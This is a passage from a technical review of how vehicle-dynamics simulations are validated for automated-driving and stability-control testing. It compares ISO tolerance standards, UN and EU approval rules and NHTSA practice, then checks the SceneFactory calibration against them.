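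The 147 studies are not all poor. A paper on the realism of camera images can reasonably compare simulated ones with recorded photographs and leave the car out, though it cannot show how the car would have driven. The survey also probably undercounts work on vehicle models, because its search required terms for both automated driving and testing, and papers that fit tyre curves or identify a car's parameters often use neither. It excludes company announcements such as Waabi's.

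The survey sorts measurements into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. The survey did not record how many of these studies trace how an error in one family leads to an error in another. This literature offers little help in determining whether a 10% error in cornering stiffness changes the outcome of a collision test. Sagmeister and colleagues' Monza study, which the survey cites, comes closest for vehicle models, but it measures a controller's tracking error, not whether the controller passes a test.

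Outsiders can seldom redo the comparisons, because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material. A paired result applies only to one release of the software, one version of the simulator and one set of operating conditions. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues propose experiments to find out which paired tests a developer must repeat after retraining the software, replacing a sensor model or modifying the vehicle, and how many wrong verdicts the developer would miss by repeating only some of them.

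## What standards and regulators ask of a simulated vehicle

Engineers validate a vehicle model for a stated use by comparing it with measurements of a real vehicle in the kinds of manoeuvre they intend to simulate. A model accepted for one range of manoeuvres still has to be validated for another. *An Applied Review of Simulation Validation Approaches on a Vehicle Dynamics Model* (Salaani, Rao and colleagues, 2021), published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives an example. The study adapted a commercial simulation to an 11.8-tonne truck and compared its results with test-track measurements of the truck. When the driver slowly increased the steering at 48 km/h, the model stayed within tolerance up to a sideways acceleration of about 5.2 m/s².

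They then drove the truck from a straight lane into a bend of 45.7 m radius, slightly faster each time. Up to about 55 km/h, the simulated and real trucks behaved similarly. On a left-hand bend at 62.6 km/h, the simulated driver turned the steering wheel to 700 degrees and left the lane, while the real driver needed 124 degrees and stayed in it. The vehicle model was only one cause of the difference, because the simulated driver steered differently and the real truck could not hold its speed. A developer who trusted the simulation at that speed would have recorded a failure that did not happen on the track.

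Salaani and colleagues warn that a model validated separately for braking and steering may be wrong when the vehicle does both at once. A model checked only with slow steering may also be wrong for quick steering. They suggest that a linear model may be good enough for testing navigation at accelerations below 0.3 g (about 3 m/s²), but that tests of stability control or automatic emergency braking need validation at higher accelerations.

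### Tolerance bands in the ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate standard for each type of manoeuvre. Under ISO 19364, which covers steady cornering, engineers test a real car at least three times and simulate the same test (ISO, 2016). They plot steering-wheel angle, sideslip angle and roll angle against sideways acceleration, then draw a band around each simulated curve and check whether the measurements fall inside it.

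Salaani and colleagues give the tolerances. For a sideways acceleration $a_y$ in m/s² and a steering-wheel angle $\delta_w$ in degrees, they are

$$\varepsilon_a = 0.1 + 0.06\,|a_y|, \qquad \varepsilon_\delta = 5 + 0.03\,|\delta_w|.$$

For the Nissan Leaf from the earlier sections, the band rejects a model that leaves out tyre slip only if the test includes more than very gentle cornering. At 80 km/h, the dynamic single-track model predicts that the driver must turn the wheel about 47 degrees to reach a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s². The kinematic model, which leaves out tyre slip, predicts 22 degrees, far outside the band. At 0.8 m/s², the two predictions differ by only 5 degrees, so the kinematic model passes. A dynamic model whose understeer constant is wrong by a quarter would pass even at 4 m/s².

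ISO 19365 covers the sine with dwell, the abrupt steering test for electronic stability control. ISO (2016) advises engineers to validate the simulation for steady cornering first, and to rule out any tool that fails. They then compare simulated and measured values at a few specified points in each run. According to Salaani and colleagues, the tolerances range from 15% for the first peak in yaw rate to 25% for the second. The tyre model must include the loss of sideways force at high slip angles and the interaction between braking and cornering.

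| Standard | Manoeuvre | Comparison | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 19364 | Steady cornering | Band around the simulated curve | Published 2016, confirmed 2023 |
| ISO 19365 | Sine with dwell | Values at a few points, within 15 to 25% | Published 2016, confirmed 2023 |
| ISO 22140 | Sudden, pulsed and repeated steering | Delays, overshoot and response at different steering frequencies | Published 2021, review closed September 2026 |
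| ISO 23985 | Gentle weaving on a straight road | 21 values, each within 15% | Draft of December 2025 |

The draft of ISO 22140 (ISO, 2020) uses a standard speed of 100 km/h. It requires at least one test that measures the vehicle's response over time, such as a steering step, and one that measures it at different frequencies. It also lets the parties involved agree on different tolerances for different applications.

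The ISO standards restrict calibration by forbidding engineers to manipulate input data for better correlation, although engineers may adapt inputs to test conditions such as road friction. The draft of ISO 23985 (ISO, 2025) clarifies that engineers may not change parameters solely to improve the match without a physical justification. Aertssen and colleagues had such a justification for reducing the stiffness of the Leaf's front tyres to match road data, because the steering system flexes under load. A search that changes twenty parameters until the loss falls does not provide a physical justification for each value.

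### Stability control approved by simulation

In countries that use type approval, an authority approves a vehicle type before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation No. 140 sets the requirements for electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning or running wide. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 88/00 Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2017) reproduces the regulation's original text.

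A steering robot performs the sine with dwell on dry pavement at increasing amplitudes. One second after the steering ends, the yaw rate must be no more than 35% of the peak it reached after the steering reversed. After 1.75 seconds, the limit is 20%. At larger steering amplitudes, the car must also have moved at least 1.83 m sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering began, or 1.52 m if its maximum mass exceeds 3,500 kg. The sideways requirement prevents a manufacturer from passing with a car that is stable only because it hardly turns.

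Once a vehicle has passed on the track, the manufacturer may use simulation to show that other versions of the same type comply. This saves repeating the test for every combination of engine, suspension and wheels. Several conditions apply:

- The manufacturer must validate the simulation against real sine-with-dwell tests.
- The model must take account of the main factors in the car's steering and roll behaviour, which typically include its tyres, suspension, brakes and load.
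- The stability control must be part of the simulation, either as software or as the real control unit connected to it.
- The manufacturer must change every parameter that differs between the tested car and the simulated version.
- A test report must accompany the approval, with track results for the stability control switched on and off.

The regulation sets no numerical tolerance for the simulation. The simulation's output must be "comparable" to the track results, judged by when the stability control activates and in what sequence. Even if the ISO 19365 tolerances were added, the simulation would be a safe basis for approval only for vehicles that pass with a comfortable margin. Suppose a real vehicle fails because its yaw rate is still 40% of its peak after one second. A simulation that predicts the yaw rate at one second correctly but overestimates the peak by 25% gives a ratio of 32%,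 and the vehicle passes.

Regulators are also discussing how the rule should apply to self-driving cars. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 140* lists 2025 proposals from the European Commission and from trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers.

### Credibility of simulations for automated driving

An automated car needs tests in thousands of situations, whereas a stability-control test has one manoeuvre and a few pass criteria. The car's sensors and software, and the traffic around it, can all be simulated. In February 2021, the UN Economic Commission for Europe presented a framework that combines simulation with track tests, road tests and audits. The EU followed in August 2022 with Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. The regulation includes a credibility assessment for the virtual toolchain, meaning all the models and programs that produce the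 simulated results.

| | UN Regulation No. 140 | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle model | Includes the main influences on steering and roll | Manufacturer documents the model, its data and its calibration, and validates individual models as well as the whole toolchain |
| Correlation with physical tests | "Comparable" output in the sine with dwell | Manufacturer chooses the measures, sets the required accuracy and reports the results |
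| Uncertainty | No estimate required | Manufacturer estimates uncertainty in inputs, parameters and model structure, and its effect on the results |
| Scope | Versions of a physically tested vehicle type | Validation scenarios cover as much as possible of the conditions in which the simulation will be used |

The main addition is accounting for uncertainty. If the uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add a safety margin to the simulated results. An uncertain friction coefficient, for example, would call for a much larger margin on snow than on dry asphalt. The EU assessment also requires a sensitivity analysis, in which the manufacturer varies parameters to find which affect the results most. Paired tests like Waabi's could supply some of the evidence about the complete toolchain.

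UN Regulation No. 171, now in force, covers driver assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It applies similar credibility principles to simulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN work plan on automated driving covers safety cases, in-service monitoring and type approval, with proposed amendments due by October 2027 and a final deadline of October 2028. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use.

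#### The United States

US carmakers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, normally without applying for approval before sale, and NHTSA checks compliance by testing cars itself. A carmaker may base its certification partly on simulation, but the ordinary process has no step at which an authority accepts its vehicle model. If NHTSA tests the car's stability control, it uses a real car on a track.

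The truck study is the agency's research, not a rule, and its disclaimer attributes the findings to the researchers alone. They recommend a measure that could serve as an acceptance threshold. They subtract the simulated motion from the average of three real runs at each moment and take the error that 95% of the moments stay below. In left turns up to 5 m/s², this error was 0.27 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 1.1 degrees per second for yaw rate.

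Because a model with small errors can still be faulty, they also recommend comparing basic properties such as understeer. The simulated truck's understeer was 2.37 degrees per g, 13% below the measured average of 2.72.

### SceneFactory as a worked check

Zhu and colleagues built SceneFactory to do research and train policies, and did not seek approval for a vehicle. The rules therefore do not apply to it, and an item missing from the next table is not a breach. The table shows how much more evidence its calibration would need before anyone could use SceneFactory to support a claim about a real car.

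| Demand | SceneFactory's published evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Documented model and calibration | Twenty parameters, the loss and its weights, five search stages | Mostly; several fitted values are missing |
| Documented manoeuvres | 139 scripted runs in five groups | Mostly; run lengths are missing |
| Stated range of use | Throttle from 10% to 100%, but no figures for tyre slip | Partly |
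| Real reference | Another simulated car | No |
| Held-out data | None; the joint refinement used every run | No |
| Error in physical units | Only a combined loss | No |
| Tolerance set before the comparison | None | No |
| Physical justification for the fitted values | Springs less than a tenth as stiff as an ordinary car's | Not for the suspension |
| Uncertainty | One value for each parameter | No |

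Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Zhu and colleagues could hold out a fifth of the 139 runs, repeat the search on the rest, and report the errors on the held-out runs in metres and degrees, much as *muSync-GS* did. They could also repeat the search from different random starts to see which parameters change.

Using a real car as the reference would require instruments and a test track. It might also show that the student model has the wrong form for these standards. ISO 19364 requires a tyre model that covers the full range of slip in the test, and SceneFactory's student has no tyre curve. The standard also requires a comparison of roll angles, which the calibration did not record.

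### Fixed thresholds or judgement by use

Salaani and colleagues argue for numerical thresholds. Without them, engineers judge by eye whether two plotted curves match, and another laboratory may disagree. Numerical thresholds let outsiders repeat the check and make it harder to lower the standard after seeing a bad result. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), Liao, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 100 people who work on or study such testing. Respondents wanted, among other things, more comprehensive testing criteria and a smaller gap between simulation and road tests. The survey covered testing in general, not tolerances for vehicle models.

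In the draft of ISO 23985, engineers divide the simulation's error by the simulated value because it varies less than a measured one. With a limit of 15%, the simulation may then overestimate the real value by 18% but underestimate it by only 13%. In one of the draft's examples, a simulation exceeds the limit on six of 21 values and fails. The engineers may then improve the model or, depending on its intended use, justify a looser tolerance.

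Lambertenghi and colleagues argue for judging evidence by the claim it supports, and do not assume that a comparison with more real components is always stronger. The EU's credibility assessment is similar in that it leaves the required accuracy to the manufacturer. The required accuracy depends on the test because the same error can be harmless in one and decisive in another. Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² and its model brakes 5% too weakly. The simulated car travels 0.6 m too far when stopping from 50 km/h and 2.5 m too far when stopping from 100 km/h. If the test requires a car to stop at least a metre before a pedestrian, the model may be adequate at the lower speed but not at the higher one. In the DynLimit benchmark, a 6% increase in the demand on the tyres turned a pass into a failure, so a general tolerance of 15% would be too loose for tests close to that boundary.

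When a vehicle model is judged by whether it is accurate enough for its intended use, the manufacturer sets the accuracy requirement and benefits if it is loose. An authority can reduce this problem by requiring the manufacturer to set the tolerance before comparing the model with the real car, and to derive it from the margin by which the car has to pass. Outsiders can then check the tolerance, but it differs for each use. The authority also needs engineers who can tell when the chosen margin is too generous.
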